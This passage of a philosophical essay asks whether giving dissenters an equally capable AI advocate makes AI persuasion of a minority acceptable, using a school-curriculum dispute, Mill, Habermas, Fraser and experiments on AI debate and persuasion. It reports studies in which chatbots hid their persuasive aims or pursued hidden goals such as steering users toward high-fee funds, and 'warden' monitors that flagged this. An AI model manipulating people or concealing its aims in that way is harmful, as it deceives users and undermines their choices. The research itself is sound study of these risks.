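The FCC's chairman is an ally of a president whom *The View* criticises, and two of its three commissioners are the president's nominees. The third, Anna Gomez, objected in February that the real purpose of the investigation was to intimidate critics, according to *This Week in Regulation for Broadcasters* (2026). An agency in that position can have a large effect without winning a case, by investigating one programme and ignoring another, or by leaving a question open until after the election.

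Democrats have used such rules as well. In the 1970s the broadcaster Fred Friendly reported that people around the Kennedy and Johnson administrations had organised Fairness Doctrine complaints against right-wing radio stations, hoping the stations would find controversial programmes too expensive and drop them.

An enforcer chosen by the 900 might check every claim the dissenters' advocate makes and accept the majority's without checking, even if the rule is equal on paper.

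The natural reply is that the risk of abuse is a reason for independent enforcement, not for abandoning equal time. Partisan officials can abuse any law, including the laws on fraud and libel, which few people would abolish. The licence case gives this reply some support, since a judge examined the FCC's motives and stopped it. Patricia McKenna also won against a government, and Coughlan against a public broadcaster.

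But courts are slow. Coughlan's final victory came more than four years after the referendum, and ABC's injunction came three weeks after the midterms. A community that relies on judges to protect its dissenters would need them to act before the vote. It could also leave the enforcer less to decide, for example by having both systems publish their hours automatically and suspending the majority's AI whenever its log shows more time than the dissenters' advocate was offered. The hundred could then check the record themselves without proving that anyone meant to treat them unfairly.

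## Fair-debate rules, and whether balance can excuse manipulation

Suppose the community finds a referee whom both sides trust. The two advocates argue equally well, every parent hears each of them for two hours, and nobody disputes the logs. According to Premise 3, persuasion under these conditions is acceptable because the inequality is gone. In their classic accounts of fair debate, John Stuart Mill and Jürgen Habermas also want the sides to be equal, but both require much more.

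### Hearing a view from people who hold it

Mill (1859) comes close to the argument from equal advocacy in *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty*. He writes that when two broad principles conflict, such as property and equality, neither will get its due unless people defend both with "equal talent and energy". He adds that if either opinion deserves extra encouragement, it is the minority one, because it represents interests that the community is probably neglecting. The hundred could cite this to support per-view allocation, or even a larger share for the minority view.

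But Mill treats equal talent as necessary, not sufficient. At the end of the chapter he lists the worst offences in debate, which include sophistry, suppressing facts and misrepresenting the other side's opinion. He wants people to condemn anyone who argues without candour, whichever side they take, and he makes no exception for those whose opponents do the same.

Mill also cares about who does the arguing. Hearing the opposing case from one's own teachers is not enough, he thinks, because they will present it in their own way and attach their refutations. People must hear it from those who believe it and will do their utmost for it. An AI advocate may do its utmost, but it would argue just as hard for the other side if somebody asked. McKenna compares such systems to the sophists of ancient Greece, who taught argument for money whatever the conclusion. (He also points out that having no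 stake can be an advantage, since people with something to gain have a motive to lie.)

Mill thought that when nobody holds an opposing view, people should invent the best arguments for it, as a skilled devil's advocate might. Here the hundred can speak for themselves, so by his standard the 900 should hear from the mother who wants religious instruction for her son. An AI could help her find figures and answer objections, but it shouldn't speak in her place.

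Mill also would not let the advocates settle the matter between themselves. Some of his contemporaries thought ordinary people needn't hear objections to their beliefs as long as trained people had answered them. He replied that nobody can know an answer is satisfactory unless the objectors get a chance to show that it isn't. If a community let the two systems argue overnight and then sent every household a one-page verdict, the parents would know who had won but not why, and the hundred could not dispute the summary.

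### Habermas's four conditions

The German philosopher Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, sets out what people have to assume when they argue in order to convince each other. The four most important assumptions are:

1. The debate excludes nobody who could make a relevant contribution.
2. All participants have an equal opportunity to contribute.
3. Participants mean what they say.
4. No coercion, external or internal, affects the exchange, so that only the better reasons lead people to answer yes or no.

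Another list of his rules, which WordDisk reproduces, also allows everyone to question any assertion.

Equal advocates help with Habermas's second condition, equal opportunity, and perhaps with the first, inclusion, but his conclusion depends on all four. Those two ensure that everybody's interests count, and the other two, the absence of deception and the absence of coercion, ensure that only reasons decide the outcome. A father who signs because the conversations will otherwise never end has not responded to the better reasons, even if his advocate spoke for as long as the majority's.

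The third condition is hard to apply to AI because it isn't clear that a system can mean what it says. But if the persuader is whoever deploys the system, as McKenna suggests, an advocate could use an argument only if the people it represents would stand by it. If the 900 don't believe that small schools leave children friendless, their system would not be allowed to suggest it.

Every real debate falls short of these conditions, so it would be unfair to reject one merely for that. Habermas also describes them as duties within argument, not moral duties, so a breach doesn't by itself show that anyone has wronged the hundred. But the 900 wanted the hundred's agreement as evidence that the common curriculum is justified to them, and a breach weakens that evidence.

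### Four versions of the school debate

The simplest way to test Premise 3 is to vary honesty and equality separately. In each version of the case, a mother who worries that her son will be lonely ends up signing the enrolment form.

| Version | What the mother hears |
|---|---|
| Honest and equal | The majority's advocate shows her that the separate school would have only nine children of her son's age. The dissenters' advocate confirms this and explains how much more time teachers would have for him. |
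| Honest and unequal | The majority's advocate gives her the same true figure. She has no advocate. |
| Manipulative and unequal | Every evening, when she is tired, the majority's advocate hints that children at small schools end up friendless. It has no evidence, and nobody replies. |
| Manipulative and equal | The hints continue. The dissenters' advocate hints back, also without evidence, that children who pray get bullied at large schools. The fear of loneliness turns out to be slightly stronger. |

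In the honest and equal version, she seems to have little to complain about. In the honest and unequal version, whether she has a complaint depends on what honesty requires. If it only rules out false statements, the majority's advocate can leave out everything that favours the separate school. Mill's standard is stricter, because he praises people who hold back nothing that favours their opponents. An advocate that met his standard would itself tell her about the extra attention from teachers. But she would still have no one with a motive to look for what the majority's system had missed, such as a building that the hundred already own.

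Giving her an equally manipulative advocate removes only the inequality. This last version is still clearly less acceptable than the honest and equal one, because her signature rests on a fear that one advocate encouraged without evidence, and the other advocate only gave her something else to fear. Inequality therefore can't be the only serious objection to one-sided persuasion.

Premise 3 is therefore false as it stands, and its defender has to add that both advocates must be honest. The comparison also raises doubts about how much equality matters, because a mother with one scrupulously honest informant may well be better off than a mother with two skilled manipulators.

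### Can two wrongs cancel?

Balance can sometimes excuse cheating. If two chess players both secretly consult a computer, neither can complain that the other had an unfair advantage, because each cheated only the other. The mother isn't a competitor in this sense. She has a complaint against the majority's advocate for exploiting her fear, and if a second advocate manipulates her, she has a complaint against that one too.

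The effects on the vote might still cancel. Suppose the majority's hints lead ten parents to sign against their better judgment, and the dissenters' hints lead ten others to refuse. The totals are the same as if nobody had manipulated anyone, but twenty parents have made a decision about their children for bad reasons. The ten signatures also can't help justify the common curriculum to the parents who gave them.

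Even this balance is unlikely, because some tactics work for only one side. Mill observed that people with unpopular opinions can get a hearing only by choosing their words with great care, whereas insults from the prevailing side deter others from expressing those opinions or listening to them. Social pressure also favors the majority. An advocate for the 900 can tell a parent that almost everyone on her street has signed, and it will usually be true. The dissenters' advocate has nothing comparable to say, however skilled it is at exploiting people's wish to fit in.

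A defender of balance might point to elections, where rival campaigns both run misleading advertisements and most people still accept the result. Mill thinks the law should not try to punish this kind of misrepresentation, because people so often do it in good faith that the law can rarely prove anyone culpable. But declining to punish citizens for bad arguments doesn't mean approving of the arguments. Mill's reason is also much weaker when a community runs the advocates itself. The community writes their instructions and can read their logs, so it can forbid unsupported hints without policing what any resident says.

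### When one advocate can expose the other's tricks

A better defence of Premise 3 is that manipulation fails against a capable opponent. If the majority's system never tells a religious father that the common timetable drops religious instruction, the dissenters' advocate can tell him in one sentence, and it can correct a false budget figure almost as quickly. On this view, a community needn't require honesty separately, because two equal advocates will enforce it on each other.

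This is a strong argument about omissions and factual errors, provided that the dissenters' advocate can see what the other system has said and can reply before the father decides. The advocate must also aim to expose the trick. One that aims only to win may use a scare of its own if that works better than an explanation, or it may accuse an honest opponent of manipulation. Some omissions also suit both sides. Suppose most families would prefer two schools on a shared site. If one advocate's job is to defend the common curriculum and the other's is to defend full separation, neither has any reason to mention that option.

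Exposure is less reliable against pressure and exploited fears, because people can recognise a trick and still be affected by it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, measured how much difference it makes to know what a persuader is doing. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot had instructions to persuade them with facts and evidence and to conceal that goal. One group saw no notice, a second saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label and a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend and the order to hide its purpose.

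| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no meaningful difference, probably because 98 to 99 percent of participants in every group realised they were talking to an AI. Reading the instructions halved the effect. Participants who read them also argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, although they were not noticeably angrier.

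The chatbot argued from evidence, and a good reason is still good after its source's motives become known, so the remaining 6.3 points should not be treated as successful manipulation. Exposing a persuader can make listeners more careful, but it can also lead them to dismiss good arguments. Some of the half that disappeared may have been lost this way, because people distrusted the campaign.

The experiment also tested exposure under more favourable conditions than a rival advocate would have. The researchers gave participants the notice before the conversation, and the chatbot was never told that they had read it. A dissenters' advocate would often speak after the hint had already influenced people, and the majority's system could deny the charge. Whether a warning from a second AI works as well would have to be tested separately. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the notice might become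 less effective as people get used to it. Still, the result favours a rule that the community should publish both advocates' instructions before either speaks.

### If only the dissenters have to listen

So far the advocates have been talking only to the hundred dissenters. Even if both advocates were honest and equally good, the arrangement would lack reciprocity, because the majority would not hear the dissenters' case as the dissenters hear the majority's.

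Suppose one in ten people who hear both advocates changes sides. If only the hundred dissenters hear them, ten switch and the majority grows from 900 to 910. Even an excellent advocate could at best have kept all hundred. If everyone hears both advocates, the dissenters still lose ten people but gain 90 from the other side, and the division becomes 820 to 180. The dissenters lose the vote either way, but only in the second arrangement does their advocate have a chance to persuade the majority.

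Habermas has a further reason to want reciprocity. He holds that a rule is valid only if everyone affected could accept its consequences without coercion, and that to test this, they must all consider the rule from one another's points of view. They may even have to revise how they describe themselves. If the hundred dissenters study the majority's reasons but the 900 never hear the dissenters' reasons, only the hundred have considered the rule from the other side's point of view.

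The 900 would benefit too, if Mill is right. He argues that people who never hear a serious objection to their opinion forget the grounds for it, and then what it means. He expects debate to help mainly calm bystanders, because open argument often makes committed partisans more extreme. In the school case, the bystanders are probably among the 900, many of whom have no strong feelings about the curriculum. A system that talks only to the hundred is talking to the people Mill thought debate was least likely to improve.

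Since the 900 are proposing to bind the hundred, it seems odd for them to be too busy to hear why the hundred object, even if they would have to give up their evenings for a dispute that hardly concerns them. In *When is Deliberation Democratic?*, Moscrop and Warren (2016) discuss a similar problem about who sets the agenda, noting that affordable housing may be urgent for a few people and of no immediate concern to most, so a majority can keep postponing it although everyone has an equal vote. They suggest giving people more say over the agenda the more an issue affects them.

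In the school case, this might entitle the hundred to put the shared site on the ballot before either advocate begins. If the only options are the common curriculum and full separation, equal speaking time can't help a compromise that isn't on the ballot. But it is hard to decide who is most affected. The 900 could reply that the common school would lose two teachers if a hundred families left.

### Whether a shared debate favours the confident

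Reciprocity assumes that a common debate is good for the dissenters. The American philosopher Nancy Fraser (1990), in *Rethinking the Public Sphere*, doubts that people can set aside differences of status and talk as if they were equals. She notes that in meetings of men and women, men tend to interrupt women more than women interrupt men, and to take longer turns. She also quotes the political scientist Jane Mansbridge's observation that subordinate groups are sometimes "heard to say 'yes' when what they have said is 'no'". A persuasion system that counts a polite answer as agreement would make the same mistake with any parent who was trying to end the conversation.

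Defenders of structured discussion think good rules can prevent this. In a Deliberative Poll, a broad sample of citizens gets briefing materials that both sides have approved. They talk in small groups with a trained moderator, question experts from both sides, and answer the same survey before and after. Siu (2017), in *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality*, examined five of these events in the United States, with 1,474 participants in 99 groups.

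Privileged participants did not consistently dominate. On average, about 52 percent of groups moved towards the initial opinion of the men and 54 percent towards that of the college graduates, which is close to chance. In the discussions of health care and education, nonwhite participants spoke for an average of 20 minutes each and white participants for 13. Siu also found no sign that those who talked most pulled others towards their views, though she could use the transcripts to test this for only two of the five events.

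A Deliberative Poll held online in May 2021 gave a more mixed result. It brought together 664 young Americans, most of them students, under an automated moderator. After allowing for race and education, men spoke about 34 percent longer than women on the first day and 54 percent longer on the second. White participants also spoke longer than others. Yet the unequal speaking time apparently did not lead to unequal influence, since opinion within the groups moved towards the initial view of the more advantaged participants only about half the time (48 to 58 percent, depending on who counted as advantaged).

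This is encouraging for a meeting of neighbours, but it doesn't show that the rules were responsible. Siu compares her results with older studies of juries, where men and better-educated members talked more, but she had no groups that discussed the same questions without the rules. The polls also differ from a contest between advocates because their moderators discouraged confrontation and no participant could produce factual claims at an AI's speed. The community might learn more from the moderators than from the balance of time, and have its AI encourage quieter parents to speak instead of trying to convert them.

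### The right to decline

Fraser also argues that one shared debate is not enough, even if it is well run. Groups with little power need what she calls subaltern counterpublics, places where they can work out what they want without the dominant group watching. Her main example is American feminism in the late twentieth century, which had its own journals, bookshops and conferences. Women in the movement invented terms such as "sexual harassment" and "date rape", which later helped them argue their case to everyone else.

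Mansbridge defends protected spaces for a related reason. The ideal in her *Using Power/Fighting Power* (1994) is a debate open to everyone, where threats and force don't interfere with the better argument. She thinks no actual democracy achieves this, so people who lose need enclaves where they can regroup and keep their ideas alive. For the hundred, that would mean at least some meetings that the majority's AI can't attend or read, and the freedom to refuse to talk with it.

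Refusing to deliberate can also be a way of taking part in politics. Toby Rollo gives the example of Indigenous people who refuse, and argues that a system which recognises only speech excludes those who act politically without speaking. One of the hundred families might stay silent because it denies that the community has any right to decide how it raises its children, and arguing about class sizes would seem to concede that right.

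There is a serious case against this. Mill thought there is always hope when people have to listen to both sides, and that errors harden when they hear only one. Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund, in *Talking with like-minded people*, note that enclaves have made groups more extreme and amplified their mistakes, although they may also make it easier for people who find disagreement difficult to engage. Refusal can also protect leaders from their own members. If a few organisers decline on behalf of all hundred families, a father whose daughter wants a science laboratory may never learn that the common school has one.

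But separation need not be permanent or complete. Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond (2009) describe forums in which disempowered people deliberated among themselves, considered a range of views without groupthink, and then persuaded outsiders that their deliberations were legitimate. These are case studies, so they show that enclaves can work this way, not that they usually do. Abdullah, Karpowitz and Raphael (2016), in *Affinity Groups, Enclave Deliberation, and Equity*, propose combining enclaves with discussions among the wider public. Fraser, too, expects counterpublics to address the rest of society eventually, and she admits that some of them are antidemocratic.

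The danger from leaders suggests that each parent, not the group, should have the right to decline. The majority could still publish its case where any of the hundred can read it, but nobody could send the system back to a parent who had said no or block a parent who wanted to hear more.

It is less clear whether the 900 should have the same right. The majority already has the votes, so it would lose nothing by refusing. *Deliberation Before The Revolution* (Fung, 2005) points out that many claims about people's duty to deliberate assume highly favourable conditions, and that the duty becomes harder to apply where force prevails over argument. This supports asking more of the side that intends to impose its decision. But if the hundred want public money for their school, they owe the taxpayers reasons too. Their claim to be left alone is strongest if they would pay for the school themselves.

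### What people object to

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch tested how acceptable people find persuasion by AI before they experience it. Early in 2026 they asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to name an issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about a campaign on the other side of that issue that wanted to contact them, which put them roughly in the position of the hundred. The descriptions varied in whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade them and whether a person or a chatbot would talk to them.

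In both countries, people rated persuasive outreach about half a point less acceptable than informative outreach on a seven-point scale. Using a chatbot instead of a person lowered the rating by about the same amount. Persuasion increased people's sense that their freedom was threatened by about 0.8 points, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for the chatbot. The chatbot did more to make them feel that campaigns should not operate this way. Combining the two was no worse than the sum of their separate effects, contrary to what the researchers expected, and in Britain it was sometimes slightly better.

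Neither complaint is obviously about inequality, so equal advocates might not answer either. A parent who objects to machines canvassing for votes is unlikely to be reassured by a second machine. The experiment can't settle this, because participants weren't offered an advocate of their own, and some may have disliked the chatbot because they imagined facing it alone. Their dislike also doesn't show that the practice is wrong.

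Participants were just as willing to talk to the chatbot as to the human campaigner, even though they found it less acceptable. So if all hundred parents agree to a conversation with the majority's AI, the community shouldn't take this as approval of being persuaded by an AI.

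## What happens to opinion when both sides have advocates

Premise 2 has a testable implication. If a capable opposing advocate enables dissenters to answer the majority's AI, parents who hear both advocates should end up with different opinions from parents who hear only one. It is less clear what those opinions would be. The advocates might cancel out, as Jones and Bergen suggested, and leave opinions unchanged. The side with the better evidence might win. Or the result might depend on something unrelated to schools, such as which advocate spoke last.

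### Competing messages

Political scientists studied this long before chatbots existed. Many early experiments gave each participant a single frame, a way of presenting an issue that emphasises one consideration. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault, in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), objected that people in a democracy usually hear from both sides. They asked Americans whether an extremist group should be free to hold a public rally, and 85 percent said yes when the question stressed free speech, compared with 45 percent when it stressed public safety.

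Other participants heard both considerations and tended to choose the answer that fitted their existing values. An experiment on government spending for the poor had the same result. Apparently, the one-sided versions had led some people to answers that didn't fit their values, and hearing the other side reversed this.

This result strongly supports equal advocacy. A mother who might have signed the enrolment form after hearing only about costs could, after hearing both sides, decide by what matters to her. But each frame in these experiments was a phrase in a survey question, and nobody adapted it to the listener or replied to objections.

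In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman varied the strength of competing arguments and how often people encountered them. One experiment concerned a proposal to limit a city's growth. A separate group had first rated possible arguments. Preserving open space was a strong argument for the proposal, and its economic cost was a strong argument against it. The weaker argument for it was that it would build a sense of community, and the weaker argument against it was that voters lacked the competence to decide such a question.

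Two strong arguments on opposite sides largely offset each other. When one side's argument was strong and the other's was weak, the strong one had more influence on opinion, and repeating the weak one did little to help it. A weak argument could even make the opposing case look better, especially to people who knew more about the subject.

If this result carries over to AI, giving the dissenters plenty of time won't make up for giving them a poor advocate when the majority has a better one. An extra hour of generalities about small schools might even leave the hundred worse off than saying nothing would. Equal capability therefore seems to matter more than equal time, at least once both sides have had enough time to make their main points.

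A "strong" argument here is one that people find compelling, so the result doesn't show that the correct side wins. A frightening story about a lonely child could count as strong without any evidence.

### The last word

Participants in these experiments saw the competing arguments at about the same time. In practice, the majority's AI might speak in March and the dissenters' advocate in May. Earlier research summarised by Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), including a 2010 study by Chong and Druckman, found that people tend to forget the first message and give more weight to the latest one. If so, the side that speaks last would have an advantage, and the vote could be lopsided even if both advocates were equally good and had equal time.

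Not everyone forgets the first message they hear. Chong and Druckman report in *Counter-Framing Effects* that people who are motivated to form a strong opinion when they first hear about an issue tend to defend it against later counterarguments. Druckman and colleagues also found that when participants could choose what to read about health care policy, the usual pattern reversed and they kept the opinion the first message had given them, apparently because they then looked for material that agreed with it.

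Whether an advocate does better by speaking first or last depends on the listener and on whether she can look things up for herself. The community can't know this for every parent, but it can have both advocates speak in the same session and choose their order at random. If the majority's AI has already been talking to parents for a month, giving the dissenters' advocate the same number of hours afterwards won't fully make up for it.

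### Two AI debaters and a judge

*AI Safety via Debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes debate between AI systems as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable systems defend different answers to a question, each attacks the other's claims, and a human judge picks a winner. The judge doesn't need to understand the whole subject. If one debater's budget for a separate school includes rent that the school wouldn't have to pay, the other can point to that item, and the judge only has to check it.

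The proposal assumes that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one. In a small demonstration, two programs argued about which digit an image showed, each revealing one pixel per turn to a third program acting as judge. The judge was right 59.4 percent of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9 percent when the debaters chose them. The task was very simple, and the demonstration left open whether people would judge verbal arguments as accurately.

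In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared debate with one-sided consultation on ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Each participant first chose which of two statements was correct. Some then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Both debaters wrote at the same time because earlier work suggested that judges can favour whoever replies second. Others had a one-sided consultation, in which they could question a single AI that defended one of the statements, whether or not it was true. Everyone then chose again.

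| What participants got | Correct before | Correct after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 out of 100 | 68 out of 100 |
| One-sided consultation (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 out of 100 | 73 out of 100 |

After the debate, 21 percent of participants had switched to the correct statement and 4 percent had switched away from it. In the consultation, participants could ask any question they liked, but slightly more switched to the wrong statement than to the correct one, and their confidence still rose by 16 points. This supports the worry about one-sided persuasion.

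But debate was far from reliable, since more than two in five participants still chose the wrong statement afterwards. Among those who had started with a mistaken view of the general subject, the share choosing correctly rose from 20 to 44 percent, so most of them were still wrong. The debate group started ten points behind the consultation group and finished nine points ahead, but with samples of this size the final gap could be due to chance. The improvement within the debate group is better evidence for debate.

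In a separate condition, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups with a neutral coordinator. The discussion did not measurably improve their accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before it and 62.2 percent after. When Carro and colleagues combined individual answers into majority votes of three, the groups' accuracy rose from 43 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. A community might therefore do reasonably well by letting people hear both advocates and then vote.

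Weaker AI systems were less dependable judges than the human result might suggest. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 percent. Most of these models already knew many of the answers, so they had less to gain than people did. Even so, a community that wants to save its parents the reading shouldn't assume that a cheap AI can judge correctly which advocate is right.

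### When no answer is correct

These experiments can show who was right because their questions have factual answers, such as whether anyone has built a supersonic passenger aircraft. Carro and colleagues explain that most research on AI debate avoids politically divisive subjects because they often have no agreed answer against which to score a judge. An earlier study used subjective questions and measured the debaters' persuasiveness rather than the judge's accuracy. It found that models argued better for positions they already held.

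The difficulty goes beyond measurement. Debate is supposed to favour the truth because an opponent can expose the weak point in a false claim. But suppose one advocate says that children should grow up among families unlike their own, and the other says that parents should be able to pass on their faith. Neither claim is a lie that the other side can refute. A parent may accept both and have to decide which matters more. If the debate changes her mind, there is no independent standard for checking whether her judgment has improved.

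But the school dispute also has a large factual part, including what the separate school would cost, how many children would be in each class, and whether the common timetable really drops religious instruction. Debate should help with these questions for the same reason that it helped with supersonic aircraft. For the rest of the dispute, the older framing experiments suggest that people who hear both sides might fall back on their own values. If so, two good advocates would reduce the number of parents who disagree because of a mistake, but wouldn't necessarily bring the 900 and the hundred closer together.

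That might disappoint a majority that wants a unanimous vote, but it would make any agreement more informative. If 12 of the hundred switched after hearing both sides, the community would have better reason to think those 12 had found something they valued in the common curriculum. It would have less reason to think so if the advocates had mostly traded appeals to fear, because those can change which value a person has in mind without correcting any fact.

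### A warning instead of an advocate

A dissenter could also have an AI that doesn't argue for her side. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a "warden", a second AI that reads a conversation as it happens and privately warns the user when it detects manipulation. It can't see the persuader's private reasoning or block its messages, and the user can ignore the warden's advice.

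In the main experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI's help. They chose a job candidate, an investment fund and a business plan, and decided which files a coding assistant could open. In two of the four conversations, picked at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as steering the user towards a fund that paid the broker higher fees. Half the design included a warden.

The AI achieved its target decision in 65.4 percent of cases without a warden and 30.4 percent with one. The reduction was between 38 and 45 percentage points in three of the tasks. It was 19 points in the hiring task, where the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance.

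The persuader was Gemini 3 Flash and the warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model. Equal capability may be expensive or impossible for dissenters to get, but if a weaker model can protect them, they don't need to match every upgrade to the majority's system. A weaker model could plausibly be enough, since it takes less skill to notice that a coding assistant has requested every file on a computer than to talk someone into agreeing.

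The human experiment had only one warden, so it can't show how much a stronger one would have added. Wachowiak and colleagues compared wardens of different strengths in simulations where AI models also played the decision-makers.

| Warden in the simulations | How often the persuader succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Weak, no more capable than the model it protected | 13.5% |
| Medium | 12.8% |
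| Strong, as capable as the persuader | 10.8% |

Almost all of the benefit came from having a warden at all. However, the simulated users followed the wardens' advice more closely than real people did, so the small differences between wardens may not predict how parents would react.

Another advantage of a warden is that, unlike an advocate, it doesn't need a list of views. It could protect a mother who wants religious instruction and a father who wants small classes without deciding whether they belong to the same side. It could also protect members of the 900 if the dissenters' advocate tried to frighten them.

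A warden can do only part of an advocate's job. It might tell a parent that the majority's AI keeps returning to her son's loneliness without offering any evidence, but it has no instruction to work out what a separate school could do for him. If every argument she hears is honest and favours the common curriculum, even a perfect warden would have nothing to report.

Warnings can also be wrong. When the AI was honest, adding a warden reduced the share of people who made the appropriate decision by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, the warden sometimes flagged ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths as an attempt to steer the user. A school debate consists largely of such discussion, so a warden that warns too readily could interrupt good arguments and leave parents distrusting everything the majority's AI said.

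Even in this experiment, warning and advocacy were hard to separate. In one exchange about the funds, the warden told the user to stick to her own calculations because they gave the best expected return. That was sound advice because the task had a best answer, but telling a parent to stick to her original view in a dispute about religious instruction would amount to taking the dissenters' side. In the simulations, wardens that gave reasons cut the persuader's success rate by 23 points more than wardens that sent only a general notice of risk, which suggests that the content of the advice matters too.

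### Dissenters who argue for themselves

It would be cheaper to let the hundred argue for themselves. Perhaps a father defending separate schools against the majority's AI will discover how good his reasons are. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, tested something similar with 527 Americans on issues such as postal voting and oil drilling. Some participants argued for their own view against the AI. Others argued against their own view while the AI defended it. A comparison group of 58 wrote essays alone, on one side or the other.

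People who defended their own view against an AI moved further towards the opposing side than people who had to argue for that side themselves. They also moved further than people who defended their own view in an essay, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Defending a position therefore didn't prevent the AI's arguments from changing people's views. A father who argues for separate schools every evening may know his case very well and still move towards the other side.

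That need not be bad. After the conversation, those participants also understood the other side better and felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them, relative to how they felt about their own side. A community might want both effects. But neither shows whether the participants changed their views for good reasons, and the AI had no equally skilled opponent.

The participants who argued against their own view came closer to hearing both sides, since they made one case and the AI made the other. Their opinions moved no further than those of people who wrote the same kind of essay alone. Two weeks later, they did slightly better on a general measure of taking other people's perspectives, but Zhu and colleagues found this in an analysis they had not planned. The exercise worked better when the AI was collaborative than when it was trying to win a debate.

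The community might use this approach with the 900, who could spend an evening making the best case they can for separate schools. This would be a small burden, and they would have to think about the dissenters' reasons instead of only listening to them. There is no strong evidence that they need an AI partner for it.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments gave one person two opposing AI advocates on a contested issue and varied how strong each advocate was. The framing studies varied strength, but used fixed messages. The debate study had two AI advocates of equal strength, but its questions had right answers and the judges could only read the debates. In the warden study, one of the two systems wasn't an advocate. Carro and colleagues mention a similar experiment from 2024, in which Li Shi and others had people read debates between several AI characters on controversial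 issues. These debates changed beliefs no more than ordinary search results did, though they seemed to help people with a strong tendency to favour their existing views.

An experiment that tested Premise 2 directly could use a dispute like the one about schools and assign people at random to six groups.

| Group | Advocate for the common curriculum | Advocate for separate schools |
|---|---|---|
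| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | Strong | None |
| 3 | None | Strong |
| 4 | Strong | Strong |
| 5 | Strong | Weak |
| 6 | Weak | Strong |

Each advocate would get ten minutes. People with only one advocate would spend the other ten minutes discussing something unrelated, and people with none would do so for all twenty. Otherwise, the researchers couldn't tell whether a second advocate had countered the first one's arguments or just taken some of its time. The strong and weak advocates could be the same model with different message-length limits, since such a limit reduced an AI's persuasiveness to that of coached human debaters in the experiments on one-sided persuasion.

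Comparing groups 5 and 6 would separate the effect of the advocates' skill from the appeal of the two positions. Suppose opinion moves 9 points towards the common curriculum when that side has the strong advocate, and 3 points away from it when the advocates swap sides. The average, 3 points towards the common curriculum, reflects the greater appeal of that position. The other 6 points in each direction come from the difference in skill. If both sides had equally strong advocates, opinion should therefore move only 3 points towards the common curriculum.

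Those 3 points might reflect better reasons or mere familiarity. To find out, the researchers could use the terms "the standard curriculum" and "opting out" with half the participants, and "common schools" and "separate schools" with the other half. If the 3 points disappear with the second set of terms, better reasons probably didn't cause them.

The average could also mislead, because changes of mind in opposite directions cancel out. The researchers should ask about people's values beforehand and check whether each person's opinion ends up closer to those values or further from them. They should also ask for an opinion after every message. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, a study of one-sided persuasion. About half of the people they tracked this way barely changed their opinions, while the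 rest moved a long way early on and then drifted partly back. With two advocates, asking after every message would show whether a reply undoes the first advocate's effect or comes too late.

The experiment would need about 4,200 people in six groups, fewer than took part in the experiments that matched an AI against champion debaters. Each group of 700 would be large enough to reliably detect a 3-point difference on a 100-point opinion scale, if the standard deviation is 20 points after adjusting for people's starting opinions. Testing the order of speaking or adding a warden would require more people. So would a follow-up a month later, because some participants would drop out.

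Group 4 matters most for Premise 2. If its members move towards the common curriculum as far as those in group 2, who heard only the majority's advocate, then an equally capable opposing advocate has not helped them answer it. If they end up near group 1 on average, and closer to their own values than group 2, the premise looks much stronger. If group 5 does as well as group 4, a weaker advocate is enough for dissenters.

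## Whether dissenters can get an advocate that is equally good and loyal to them

In an experiment, researchers can assign each side a strong advocate. In the school dispute, somebody has to find a system that argues as well for the hundred dissenters as the majority's system argues against them. That system also has to serve the dissenters' interests rather than those of the company that built it or the community that paid for it. Premise 4 assumes that a community can arrange both.

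### One model on both sides

The simplest plan is to run one model as both advocates and change only the instructions. Both advocates then have the same training and speed. But a model may argue better for some positions than for others.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested four models on questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. One was whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The researchers asked each model every question several times and in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which all four models gave stable answers, and treated a stable answer as the model's belief. The models then debated each other in pairs, each arguing both sides, and a weaker model picked the winner. All four did better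 when defending the answer they had already given.

If the community's model recommends the common curriculum whenever anyone asks, the hundred dissenters may get a worse advocate from it than the 900 do.

A weakness of the study is that the judge's own opinion probably decided many of the debates. On any given question, it chose the same answer about 85 percent of the time, whoever was arguing for it. If the judge and the debaters shared opinions, a model arguing against its own belief was also arguing against the judge's. For example, one question was whether a judge should accept a bribe. A model defending the bribe would probably lose, as would an excellent human lawyer. No people judged these debates, so the size of the effect on parents is unknown.

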